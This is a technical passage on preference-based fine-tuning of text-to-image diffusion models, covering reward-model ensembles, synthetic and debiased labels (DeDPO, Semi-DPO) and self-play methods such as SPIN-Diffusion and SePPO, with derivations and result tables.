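Combining reward models is the usual remedy, and Karthik and colleagues chose five for this reason. It works only for some errors. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $k$ models has an error variance of

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

If each reward model's error has a variance of 1, averaging the scores of five models with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance to 0.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five models only reduces it to 0.68, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.6.

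Errors that differ between reward models are less harmful than errors they share. Wang and colleagues added random noise to the PickScore values they trained on. Even with the most noise, SD1.5 reached an ImageReward score of 0.70, compared with 0.81 without noise and 0.17 before training. Random errors partly cancel because they push the model in different directions on different images, whereas a shared preference for bright colors or attractive faces always pushes it the same way.

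Reward models can make the same errors because some share a base model or related training data. PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and HPSv3 was trained on HPDv3, which extends the dataset behind HPSv2. HPSv2 and HPSv3 labels also produced similar results in inpainting. BrushNet's HPSv3 score on BrushBench rose from 5.75 to 6.01 after training with HPSv3 labels and to 5.98 with HPSv2 labels, but stayed at 5.75 with PickScore labels. An ensemble that includes both HPSv2 and HPSv3 therefore counts largely the same preferences twice.

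*Follow-Your-Preference++* tested an ensemble that ranks the 16 candidates with each reward model and averages the ranks. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, with the best single reward model for each case.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Ensemble labels | Best single reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet, BrushBench | 79.4 | 82.2 | 82.7 (PickScore) |
| BrushNet, EditBench | 57.0 | 59.0 | 59.6 (PickScore) |
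| FLUX.1 Fill, BrushBench | 83.9 | 84.6 | 84.7 (HPSv2) |
| FLUX.1 Fill, EditBench | 67.0 | 67.5 | 68.2 (HPSv2) |

The ensemble was never the best but always came close, while the best single reward model changed from PickScore to HPSv2. This makes the ensemble a safer choice for a developer who doesn't know in advance which reward model will suit the generator. HPSv2 and PickScore have opposite color biases that offset each other, and the ensemble's images fell between theirs in brightness, composition and color. The researchers later found that the ensemble could still be over-optimized, so they calibrated the reward models against each other to reduce the problem.

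Combining reward models doesn't remove the errors they all share. Three of Syn-Pic's five reward models (PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1) favor attractive faces, so they can outvote the other two. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a non-diffusion generator, with HPS, with an object detector, and with both. Using both gave steadier gains, but the images still had duplicated limbs and distorted objects, as they did with either reward alone.

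They then collected 202 pairs in which one image was clean and the other had visible artifacts, and recorded which image each reward model ranked higher.

| Reward model | Clean image | Tie | Image with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

For this kind of difference, HPS labels are little better than chance, and the aesthetic score usually favors the wrong image. Hong and colleagues added their own reward, ArtifactReward, which uses a vision-language model to check whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. A program refined the model's instructions on about 200 examples. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised Janus-Pro's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Adding a scorer that detects something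 the others miss can help more than adding another scorer of general preference.

### One vote for each criterion

*BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) relabeled the existing pairs in Pick-a-Pic, which avoids the change of images that complicates the Syn-Pic comparison. Four scorers (HPS, CLIP, PickScore and the aesthetic score) each vote for one image in the pair, and the majority decides the label. If the vote is tied 2 to 2, the pair has no winner.

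They trained SD1.5 with different labels and measured how often the trained models beat the original on each of the same four scorers. For every prompt, they generated five images with each model and compared each model's best score.

| Labels on the Pick-a-Pic pairs | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human choices (Diffusion-DPO) | 71% | 57% | 56% | 53% |
| HPS only | 90% | 49% | 57% | 14% |
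| CLIP only | 11% | 58% | 59% | 63% |
| Aesthetic score only | 52% | 27% | 56% | 58% |
| Sum of the raw scores | 70% | 32% | 54% | 54% |
| Sum of standardized scores | 84% | 43% | 60% | 62% |
| Majority vote | 85% | 78% | 64% | 69% |

Training on one scorer's labels can make the model score much worse on another. The model trained on HPS labels beat SD1.5 on the aesthetic score only 14% of the time, and the model trained on CLIP labels beat SD1.5 on HPS only 11% of the time. Labeling pairs by the sum of the raw scores did little to fix this. The results were similar to those for aesthetic labels alone, probably because the aesthetic score varies more than HPS and dominates the sum.

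The majority vote has the best overall results, but only partly because of the labels. BalancedDPO also replaces the reference model with the current policy every 100 steps. Without these updates, the win rates with majority labels were 63%, 61%, 47% and 54%. Those are higher than with human labels for CLIP, about equal for the aesthetic score, and lower for HPS and PickScore. The same four models supplied the votes and judged the results, which should have favored the majority labels. So on these pairs, replacing human choices with a vote brought no clear benefit by itself.

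A majority label can also hide a conflict between qualities. For example, an image that doesn't match the prompt can be labeled the better one because three scorers rate it higher and only CLIP rates it lower. Jang and colleagues' MCDPO keeps the judgments separate.

### Vision-language models as labelers

Older reward models mostly add a scoring function to CLIP or a similar network. Newer ones, such as HPSv3 and UnifiedReward, start from large vision-language models, which can answer questions about an image. UnifiedReward assesses images by several criteria and writes its score as text. A developer can also ask a general model such as GPT-4o to compare two images, without training it for the task.

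HPSv3 and UnifiedReward aren't consistently better labelers than HPSv2 and PickScore. In the BrushNet experiment, GPT-4 rated the results 80.6 with HPSv3 labels and 80.3 with UnifiedReward labels, slightly above the 79.9 with HPSv2 but below the 82.7 with PickScore. With FLUX.1 Fill, UnifiedReward labels left the rating almost unchanged at 83.95, while HPSv3 labels raised it to 84.6, close to the rating with HPSv2.

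In the artifact test, UnifiedReward gave both images the same score in 92 of 202 pairs, perhaps because it has only a limited number of possible scores. When its scores differed, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 68% for ImageReward. Discarding the ties would give more reliable labels but leave only about half the pairs.

In *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) regard the quality and bias of the model giving the feedback as central concerns. The bias is particularly easy to miss when similar vision-language models label the pairs and evaluate the result. A few human labels can help detect and correct it.

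*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines a model of general preference with separate checks. The preference model learned from about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on the Arena Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. During its training, the researchers randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images so that it would rely less on such properties. One check rewards content the prompt requests, and another penalizes unwanted additions, such as the unrequested people described in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*. A further penalty targets forms of reward hacking that the researchers had already observed. The researchers used these scores as rewards, but the scores could also label preference pairs.

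## Combining a few human labels with many synthetic ones

A developer who can't afford human labels for every pair could have people judge a small share and let a model label the rest. Pham and colleagues tested this with 5,000 pairs at a time, keeping the human labels for 1,250 and having Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL label the other 3,750. Naive mixing treats both kinds of label as equally good. When they trained SD1.5 on Pick-a-Pic pairs this way, its PickScore was slightly lower than with the 1,250 human labels alone. Their method, DeDPO (debiased DPO), uses the human labels to measure the synthetic labeler's bias and subtract it from the loss.

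### Why a consistent bias doesn't average out

Qwen's choices differ systematically from those of Pick-a-Pic users. Qwen tends to choose images with coherent content and a consistent style, and it gives little weight to prompt words for photographic realism, such as "8k" or "hyper-detailed". The users care more about realism and often accept an image that misses some of the requested style.

Suppose that many pairs contain one photorealistic image and one that keeps more closely to the requested style. To use invented numbers, people choose the photorealistic image 70% of the time, but Qwen gives it only a 20% chance. If a quarter of these pairs have human labels, the average label is

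$$\frac{0.7 + 3 \times 0.2}{4} = 0.325$$

and the policy learns to favor the image that most people reject. More synthetic labels make this worse. With 1,250 human labels and 98,750 synthetic ones, the average is 0.206, almost exactly Qwen's own opinion. Random label flips, by contrast, only weaken a preference as long as most labels are right.

Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023) proved in *Doubly Robust Self-Training* that this problem arises even in a task as simple as estimating an average. If synthetic values greatly outnumber real ones, collecting more data cannot reduce the error of the mixed estimate below a level set by the labeler's average error.

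### The DeDPO loss

To derive the correction, it helps to write the DPO loss without fixing in advance which image won. Call the images $A$ and $B$, and let $z$ be 1 if a person preferred $A$ and 0 if they preferred $B$. The policy's implied probability that $A$ wins is

$$p_\theta = \sigma\big(-\beta\,[s(A) - s(B)]\big)$$

and the DPO loss becomes an ordinary classification loss:

$$\ell(z) = -z \log p_\theta - (1 - z)\log(1 - p_\theta)$$

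The synthetic label $\hat z$ can take the place of $z$, and it can be a probability such as 0.2. If people labeled $n_h$ of the $n$ pairs, the naive loss averages $\ell(z)$ over those pairs and $\ell(\hat z)$ over the rest. One can get the same result by starting with synthetic labels on every pair and then swapping in the human ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{all}} \ell(\hat z) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human}} \big[\ell(z) - \ell(\hat z)\big]$$

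The second sum measures how much the loss changes when human labels replace synthetic ones. It covers only a quarter of the pairs in this example, so it removes only about a quarter of the bias. DeDPO scales it up to represent the whole dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DeDPO}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{all}} \ell(\hat z) + \frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{\text{human}} \big[\ell(z) - \ell(\hat z)\big]$$

The only difference is that $1/n_h$ replaces $1/n$ in the second term. Zhu and colleagues had made the same change for image classification and object detection.

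The loss is linear in the label, so a program can implement DeDPO by changing the target of each human-labeled pair to

$$\hat z + \frac{n}{n_h}(z - \hat z)$$

With 1,250 human labels among 5,000 pairs, the factor $n/n_h$ is 4. If Qwen gives the photorealistic image a label of 0.2 and a person prefers it, the target is $0.2 + 4 \times 0.8 = 3.4$. If the person prefers the other image, the target is $0.2 - 4 \times 0.2 = -0.6$. People choose the photorealistic image 70% of the time, so the human-labeled pairs have an average target of $0.7 \times 3.4 - 0.3 \times 0.6 = 2.2$. The other three quarters of the pairs keep their target of 0.2, and the average over all of them is

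$$\frac{2.2 + 3 \times 0.2}{4} = 0.7$$

which is the human preference.

A target of 3.4 can't be a probability, so $p_\theta$ can never reach it. The strength of a pair's push on the policy is the target minus $p_\theta$. This difference starts at 2.9, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary label, and is still 2.4 when the policy gives the person's choice a probability of 1. Only similar pairs with lower targets, such as 0.2 or −0.6, pull the policy back. The method therefore relies on the network treating similar pairs alike. A network that memorized the human-labeled pairs individually could keep lowering its loss on them without learning what people prefer.

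Pham and colleagues filled half of each batch with human-labeled pairs and half with the others, so that every update included the correction. The human-labeled pairs then appear twice as often as in random batches, so the factor drops from 4 to 2 to keep the correction's total weight the same. The target in the example becomes $0.2 + 2 \times 0.8 = 1.8$. Balanced batches also help naive mixing by raising its average label from 0.325 to 0.45, but the policy still learns to favor the wrong image.

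### When the correction is unbiased

If the human-labeled pairs are a random sample of all the pairs, then for any fixed policy the expected DeDPO loss equals the loss that the developer would get if people labeled every pair. The average of $\ell(\hat z)$ over the human-labeled pairs has the same expected value as its average over the whole dataset, so these two terms cancel in expectation and only the human loss remains. This holds however inaccurate the synthetic labeler is. But the loss is unbiased only relative to the human labels, so a user's habit of choosing realism over what the prompt asks for stays in the data.

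The cancellation depends on how the developer chooses the pairs for people to judge. If people judge only easy pairs, on which Qwen rarely makes mistakes, the correction will be too small for the difficult ones. In one experiment, Pham and colleagues didn't choose the pairs at random. They ranked Pick-a-Pic by PickScore, kept 1,250 human labels from the top 5,000 pairs, and added lower-ranked pairs with synthetic labels. Naive mixing did best with 8,800 synthetic labels and then got worse. DeDPO kept improving slightly up to 38,800 and declined less than naive mixing at 98,800. The correction evidently still helped, but the theorem doesn't cover this case, because the correction used no human labels from the lower-ranked pairs.

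A developer may also want to combine old human labels, such as Pick-a-Pic's, with synthetic labels on images from a newer generator. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this situation for language models. Its version of the correction gives more weight to the human-labeled pairs that most resemble the synthetic ones. The weights come from a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart, so the same method could work for images if the old dataset contains some pairs like the new ones. In the paper's experiments, the corrected models came close to models trained only on clean labels, but a reward model or another language model provided the labels in place of people.

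The labeler must also be independent of the human labels used in the correction. If it had memorized those 1,250 labels, $z - \hat z$ would be zero on these pairs and the correction would vanish, even if the labeler were often wrong about the other 3,750. Qwen meets this condition because its developers trained it separately and it stays fixed.

Even when both conditions hold, the correction is right only on average, and 1,250 labels give a noisy estimate of it. Pham and colleagues say they can't guarantee that DeDPO will never do harm, and one of their tests suggests that it sometimes does. When they randomly flipped half of the synthetic labels, which left no information in them, SD1.5 reached a PickScore of 21.65 with DeDPO and 21.56 with naive mixing, both below the 21.76 it reached with the human labels alone. CLIP's labels also matched people's choices only half the time, yet they worked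 nearly as well with DeDPO as Qwen's did. This makes sense if CLIP's errors, unlike random flips, follow a pattern that a network can learn from 1,250 corrections and apply to other pairs.

### Results on Pick-a-Pic and HPDv2

Each cell in the table gives a model's average PickScore and then its HPSv3 score on 1,632 test prompts. The 5,000 pairs from each dataset are the ones ranked highest by PickScore.

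| Labels used for training | SD1.5, Pick-a-Pic | SDXL, Pick-a-Pic | SD1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, HPDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 / 4.99 | 22.57 / 6.53 | 21.61 / 4.75 | 22.48 / 6.28 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 synthetic, naive mixing | 21.71 / 5.07 | 22.61 / 6.71 | 21.69 / 4.76 | 22.52 / 6.38 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 synthetic, DeDPO | 21.91 / 5.19 | 22.83 / 6.99 | 21.71 / 4.79 | 22.55 / 6.46 |
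| 5,000 human | 21.88 / 5.15 | 22.84 / 7.01 | 21.61 / 4.79 | 22.53 / 6.49 |

Across 15 random seeds, the standard deviation is 0.011 to 0.017 for PickScore and 0.06 to 0.07 for HPSv3. On Pick-a-Pic, DeDPO's PickScore lead over naive mixing is more than ten times the standard deviation, and DeDPO roughly matches training on four times as many human labels. On HPDv2, its lead of 0.02 to 0.03 is too small to separate the two methods clearly. Nineteen of the 20 standard deviations reported for HPDv2 match those for Pick-a-Pic to three decimal places, which is very unlikely in separate experiments, so the true spread on HPDv2 is uncertain.

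Qwen agreed with the human labels on about 83% of the Pick-a-Pic pairs and 93% of the HPDv2 pairs. Pham and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on HPDv2 to there being fewer errors left to correct. The HPDv2 scores are also a poor measure of how well a model learned its labels. With SD1.5, for instance, 5,000 human labels gave the same PickScore as 1,250.

The choice of pairs also matters. With 5,000 pairs drawn at random from Pick-a-Pic, DeDPO's PickScore lead over naive mixing shrank to 0.06 for SD1.5 and 0.01 for PixArt-Σ. DeDPO still had a clear advantage on ImageReward, where it scored highest of the four training methods on 28.7% of prompts for both models, compared with 23.1% and 22.2% for naive mixing.

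About 20 people per comparison judged around 800 pairs of images without knowing which model had made each image. The percentages below leave out ties, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Question | DeDPO over naive mixing | 5,000 human labels over DeDPO | 5,000 human labels over naive mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 57.3% (53.7 to 60.8) | 53.7% (49.4 to 57.8) | 57.3% (53.4 to 61.1) |
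| General preference | 54.1% (50.4 to 57.7) | 54.0% (50.1 to 57.9) | 56.3% (51.5 to 60.9) |
| Match to the prompt | 53.4% (49.0 to 57.8) | 51.0% (44.3 to 57.5) | 58.6% (53.0 to 63.7) |

People preferred DeDPO to naive mixing by a modest margin, mainly for its visual quality, which fits the idea that DeDPO restores some of the realism that Qwen's labels underweight. They also slightly preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to DeDPO, though the automatic scores for the two were nearly the same. The human comparison didn't include the model trained on 1,250 human labels alone, so the evidence that adding corrected synthetic labels helps comes only from automatic scorers.

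### Semi-DPO and labels from the model being trained

A diffusion model trained with DPO can label pairs. For any two images, the sign of the quantity inside the sigmoid in the DPO loss shows which one the model ranks higher, and its size can serve as a measure of confidence. Liu and colleagues use this in Semi-DPO, a method for datasets where people have labeled every pair but many labels are doubtful.

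Semi-DPO first filters the human labels in Pick-a-Pic for reliability. It keeps a pair's label only if five scorers (PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, the aesthetic score and ImageReward) all agree with the user's choice. This leaves 176,999 of the 851,293 pairs labeled, or about 21%. The method discards the other labels but keeps those pairs' images.

It then trains a first version of the model on the trusted pairs and uses it to label the rest, separately for each noise level. Heavy noise hides fine detail, so the winner of a pair can change with the noise level. The next version trains on the trusted pairs and the pairs that the previous version labeled most confidently, and the process can repeat.

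The model can become more and more confident in its own mistakes. To limit this, Liu and colleagues include the trusted pairs in every round and at first accept only the most confident 20% of the new labels at each noise level. On 3,992 held-out trusted pairs, the model picked the agreed winner about 72% of the time when there was little noise, but only 59% at the highest noise levels. They therefore required more confidence at any level where accuracy was below 70%. A user and five scorers all agreed on these test pairs, so they are probably easier than the pairs the model has to label. The labels it is confident in should be more accurate than average, but the test doesn't show by how much.

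The scores below are for SD1.5 on the HPSv2 benchmark prompts. ImageReward helped to choose the trusted pairs, while MPS did not.

| Training | ImageReward | MPS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.139 | 12.21 |
| Diffusion-DPO on all user labels | 0.339 | 12.74 |
| Trusted pairs only | 0.569 | 13.04 |
| One round of self-labeling | 0.798 | 13.50 |
| Two rounds of self-labeling | 0.816 | 13.51 |

About half of the gain in ImageReward over Diffusion-DPO comes before any self-labeling. The first round of self-labeling adds about the same amount, and the second adds little. Each round ran for 4,000 training steps, compared with 1,600 on the trusted pairs, so some of the gain may come from longer training. The first two stages together took 132 GPU hours, less than the 192 for Diffusion-DPO.

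The results for SDXL are mixed. On the same prompts, Semi-DPO beat Diffusion-DPO 61.2% of the time on the aesthetic score and 54.4% on MPS, but only 41.9% on PickScore and 42.5% on CLIP. The method also trusts a user's choice only when five scorers rate the chosen image higher. Any bias the scorers share, such as one toward attractive faces, can therefore pass from the trusted pairs into the labels the model assigns itself, while unusual but sincere choices are discarded.

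Pham and colleagues tested self-labeling in their own setting, citing Semi-DPO and *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025), a related method for language models. They trained SD1.5 on Pick-a-Pic with 1,250 human labels and used the policy to label the other 3,750 pairs.

| Source of the synthetic labels | PickScore with naive mixing | PickScore with DeDPO |
|---|---|---|
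| Qwen2.5-VL | 21.71 | 21.91 |
| The policy itself | 21.79 | 21.84 |

Without correction, the policy's own labels worked better than any outside labeler's in the test. Correction improved the result by only 0.05 with the policy's labels, compared with 0.20 with Qwen's. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the policy's labels violating the independence condition. The policy has trained on the 1,250 human labels, so it agrees with them more than it would with new ones, and the correction underestimates its errors.

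The policy's labels may also have had fewer errors to correct. By the end of training, they matched people's choices on 95% of the pairs without human labels, and Qwen's gain was also small on HPDv2, where it agreed with people on 93%. A developer could separate these explanations by training a copy of the model on half of the human labels, letting it label the remaining pairs, and using the other half for the correction. This would restore independence but leave only 625 labels for the correction.

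## Good images as winners and the model's own samples as losers

Semi-DPO uses the model to label existing images. In self-play, an earlier version of the model generates the loser, and the developer supplies a good image as the winner. Nobody compares the two images, because the label depends only on each image's source. Self-play therefore allows preference training on the many datasets that have only one image per prompt.

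*Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for diffusion models under the name SPIN-Diffusion. SPIN-Diffusion adapts a method for language models, which was inspired by game-playing programs that improve by competing with earlier copies of themselves.

### A round of SPIN-Diffusion

SPIN-Diffusion starts with a trained model, version 0, and a set of prompts with one target image each. Every round has the same steps:

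1. The current version $k$ generates an image for each prompt.
2. A copy of version $k$ trains on pairs in which the target image wins and the generated image loses. Version $k$ itself stays frozen as the reference model.
3. The trained copy becomes version $k+1$. In the next round it generates the losers and serves as the reference.

The winning images stay the same in every round, but the losing images improve as the model does. For the prompt "red and green eagle", version 0 might generate a blurry bird with three wings. Training on the pair moves the model away from blur and extra wings. Version 1 might then generate a sharp bird with dull feathers, so the next round moves the model toward brighter colors.

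Yuan and colleagues describe this as a game in which one player tries to tell target images from generated ones and the other tries to generate images that pass as targets. A single network can play both parts. It tells the images apart by how much more probable each one is under its current weights than under version $k$, so learning to recognize the targets also makes it more likely to generate images like them.

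Let $s_k(x)$ be the policy's denoising error on an image minus that of version $k$, and let $x^w$ be the target and $x'$ the generated image. The loss in round $k$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(-\beta\,[\,s_k(x^w) - s_k(x')\,]\big)\Big]$$

The method allows any convex, decreasing function $\ell$. If $\ell(u) = -\log\sigma(u)$, the loss is the Diffusion-DPO loss with a reference that changes between rounds. The exact loss uses every intermediate image from each sample's generation. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues instead add fresh noise to the finished sample, as Diffusion-DPO does.

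### Matching and pushing

The gradient has the same two parts as in Diffusion-DPO. One trains the policy toward the target, and the other moves it away from the old version's image. Yuan and colleagues call these parts "matching" and "pushing". The gradient weight returns to one half at the start of every round, because the policy and the reference are then identical.

On average, the pushing term does almost nothing at the start of a round. Each step of the sampler draws the next image $x'_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian distribution centered on version $k$'s prediction $\mu_k$. If the policy predicts $\mu_\theta$ instead, its average squared error on that step is

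$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x'_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x'_t)\|^2 = \text{constant} + \|\mu_k(x'_t) - \mu_\theta(x'_t)\|^2$$

The error on the losing samples is smallest when the policy still equals version $k$, so its gradient is zero there. The first update of a round is therefore ordinary SFT on average. This holds exactly for the exact loss and approximately with fresh noise. Once the policy has moved, the pushing term drives it further from version $k$.

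A toy model that outputs a single number shows the effect. Suppose version $k$ outputs 0, every target is 1, and the policy now outputs $m$. SFT minimizes $(m-1)^2$, whose gradient is $2(m-1)$. With the pushing term, and without the gradient weight, the gradient is $2(m-1) - 2m = -2$ for every $m$. SFT's step shrinks to half its original size at $m = 0.5$ and to zero at $m = 1$, but with the pushing term the step stays the same size, so the model moves past the target.

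The shrinking gradient weight limits this overshoot, and the next round can correct it. If the policy ends the round at 1.2, the new loser is also 1.2. The gradient is then $2(m-1) - 2(m-1.2) = 0.4$, which pulls the output back toward 1.

### The ceiling set by the target images

Yuan and colleagues prove that if SFT on the target images could still improve version $k$ of the model, the next round will change the model, given a suitable loss scale. Training can therefore stop only at a model that SFT on those images can't improve.

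The other theorem is that a model is at a stopping point when its images follow the same distribution as the targets. Winners and losers then have the same distribution, so the argument of $\ell$ is zero on average for any policy. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average loss can't fall below $\ell(0)$ (0.693 for the DPO loss), which the unchanged model already achieves.

The theorems don't guarantee that every round improves the model or that it will reach the target distribution in a practical number of rounds. The first theorem also depends on a loss scale chosen to make it true. A model that SFT can't improve with these images might still improve with better ones.

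The model can therefore become only as good as the target images. If they have stiff poses or waxy skin, a model that matches them perfectly will reproduce those flaws. A model that already produces better images than the targets would get worse. Methods in which a judge compares fresh samples don't have this limit, though their results depend on the judge.

The ceiling isn't completely rigid, because a model can exaggerate the ways in which the targets differ from its own samples. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, studied a closely related loss that treats the model as a detector of generated images. With the scale $\beta$ multiplying the full log-probability ratio, the best policy for certain settings is

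$$p_\theta(x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1-1/\beta}\; p_{\text{target}}(x)^{1/\beta}$$

When $\beta = 1$, this is the target distribution. A smaller $\beta$ overshoots it. Suppose 60% of the target images and 40% of the reference model's images have dark backgrounds. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula gives dark backgrounds a weight of $0.6^2/0.4 = 0.9$ and other backgrounds $0.4^2/0.6 = 0.27$, so about 77% of the trained model's images have dark backgrounds. This helps if dark backgrounds look better, but the loss exaggerates any difference between the two sources, including differences that make the images worse.

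Self-play can also help when the targets are images the model has already learned from. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned image models on the standard datasets they were trained on. Without guidance, FID on ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels fell from 1.96 to 1.26. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. They explain that ordinary training severely penalizes a model for giving any training image too little probability, so a model of limited size spreads its probability too widely and produces some blurry or unrealistic images. Using the model's own samples as losers makes those images less likely.

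### Results on Pick-a-Pic

Yuan and colleagues used SPIN-Diffusion to fine-tune SD1.5, with the winning images from Pick-a-Pic as targets. The method did not use the dataset's losing images, but it still depended on human preferences, because users had chosen the winners. The targets were also generated images, and many came from stronger models, such as Dreamlike and an early version of SDXL.

The table gives average scores on 500 Pick-a-Pic test prompts, keeping the best of five images for each prompt.

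| Training of SD1.5 | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.20 | 5.77 | 0.82 |
| SFT on the winners | 21.45 | 5.95 | 1.11 |
| Diffusion-DPO, trained by Yuan and colleagues | 21.89 | 5.89 | 1.05 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 1 | 21.67 | 6.12 | 1.01 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 2 | 21.96 | 6.24 | 1.11 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 22.00 | 6.25 | 1.12 |

After two rounds, SPIN-Diffusion had a higher PickScore than Diffusion-DPO, which also used the human-rejected images. PickScore rose by 0.47 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.05 in the third. The third round used a learning rate 400 times lower than the first two, which limited how much the model could change, so the small gain doesn't show that no further improvement was possible.

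SPIN-Diffusion's clearest advantage is on the aesthetic score. Its final version beat Diffusion-DPO on 86.8% of prompts by aesthetic score, 62.4% by PickScore and 55.8% by ImageReward. But Jang and colleagues found that the aesthetic score barely tracks which images Pick-a-Pic's users choose. On the 3,200 prompts of the HPSv2 benchmark, SPIN-Diffusion and the public Diffusion-DPO model had nearly the same PickScore (22.34 and 22.30) and ImageReward (1.13 and 1.14). The evidence that SPIN-Diffusion is better overall is therefore weaker than the aesthetic scores suggest.

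Yuan and colleagues also tried continuing the first round for more epochs, with SD1.5 still supplying the losers and serving as the reference. This lowered PickScore and HPS, whereas moving on to the second round raised them. A new round replaces both the losers and the reference, so this test can't separate their effects. Some of the gain may come from updating the reference, as it did in BalancedDPO.

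### When the sample is better than the target

Self-play labels the generated image as the loser even when it is better than the target. This mislabeling becomes more common as the model approaches the quality of the targets. If the model matched them exactly, its image would be better in about half of all pairs, so the labels for individual pairs would be no more accurate than chance.

These wrong labels do less harm than the same number of errors in human labels would. In theory, the matching and pushing terms balance once the two distributions are equal, so the wrong labels cancel on average. But before then, a good sample labeled as the loser can push the model away from something it already does well, and a small batch may not contain enough similar targets to compensate.

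Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *SePPO*, try to address this with what they call an anchor test. Their method differs from SPIN-Diffusion in drawing the reference model at random from all earlier checkpoints, which also generates the losing image. Before each update, the program compares the policy with that checkpoint on the target image:

- If the policy denoises the target better than the checkpoint does, the program treats the generated image as a loser, as in Diffusion-DPO.
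- Otherwise, the program trains the policy toward both images.

With $s$ again denoting the policy's error minus the reference's, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,s(x^w) - a\,s(x')\,]\big), \qquad a = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s(x^w) < 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The test is based on how well the checkpoint and the policy each handle the good image, not on the sample itself. The rationale is that a checkpoint that handles the good image better is probably the better model, so the policy shouldn't reject its samples. But if the prompt asks for two owls, and the good image shows three while the sample correctly shows two, the test can still mark the sample as the loser. The theorem offered in support of the test is about a model's average error in predicting noise, and doesn't establish which of two particular images is better.

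The test detects when the policy has become worse than the reference at denoising the winner, a problem Fu and colleagues also saw in Diffusion-DPO. An ablation supports this interpretation. It tested a variant that trains only on the target when the test fails, instead of also training toward the generated image. The results hardly changed, so the benefit seems to come from no longer pushing the model away from the generated image.

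The scores below are for SD1.5 on the Pick-a-Pic validation prompts. They aren't comparable with the best-of-five scores above.

| Training of SD1.5 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.53 | −0.16 |
| SFT on the winners | 21.32 | 0.52 |
| SPIN-Diffusion | 21.55 | 0.48 |
| SePPO without the anchor test | 20.88 | 0.37 |
| SePPO, only the target when the test fails | 21.56 | 0.61 |
| SePPO | 21.57 | 0.62 |
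| SePPO, random Pick-a-Pic images as targets | 21.33 | 0.52 |

Without the anchor test, SePPO did worse than SFT, so the model's own samples were harmful as losers in that setup. SPIN-Diffusion has no such test and still reached a PickScore of 21.55. Its developers chose a separate loss scale, learning rate or number of steps for each round, which may have limited the loss term that pushes the model away from the losers. SePPO avoids that tuning, but its PickScore is only 0.02 higher than SPIN-Diffusion's and its aesthetic score is lower (5.77 compared with 5.93).

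For the version in the last row of the table, the researchers took targets at random from both the winners and the losers in Pick-a-Pic. The model still achieved about three quarters of the full method's gain in PickScore, so most of the improvement didn't require knowing which images people had chosen. Many Pick-a-Pic images came from generators stronger than SD1.5, so even a rejected image may have been better than what SD1.5 would generate.

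### Checking that the loser is worse

Another way to avoid rejecting good samples is to generate several and use only the worst as the loser. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *DesignDiffusion*, did this for posters, logos and other designs that contain words. They first fine-tuned SDXL on about a million design images, with additional training methods to improve its spelling. For the self-play stage, the model generated 10 candidates per prompt, and a vision-language model read the text in each. The candidate with the worst text became the loser, and the original design was the winner.

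The number of candidates matters because the model was already fairly good at spelling, with a text accuracy of 61.6% before self-play. If that were the chance of correct text in any given image, a single random sample would be unsuitable as a loser more than 60% of the time because its text would be correct. The chance that all 10 candidates are correct would be $0.616^{10}$, or less than 1%. The true chance of 10 correct candidates is probably higher, since some prompts ask for short words that the model nearly always spells correctly.

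Training on 1,500 such pairs raised text accuracy from 61.6% to 63.1%, but FID worsened slightly, from 19.29 to 19.87. The earlier stages had raised accuracy far more, from SDXL's original 24.1% to 61.6%. Wang, Bao and colleagues suggest that FID worsened because they chose the losers only by text accuracy, and that also considering image quality would help. Taking the worst candidate as the loser ensures a real difference on the measure used to choose it, but an image with misspelled words can still have a better layout than the target.

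People can also check whether the target image is better than the model's samples. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes annotators who first compare the image generator's samples with a reference image, if the prompt has one, and either a sample or the reference can be the winner in a pair. This requires human labor, which self-play otherwise avoids once the targets are chosen.

### Ranking without the sigmoid

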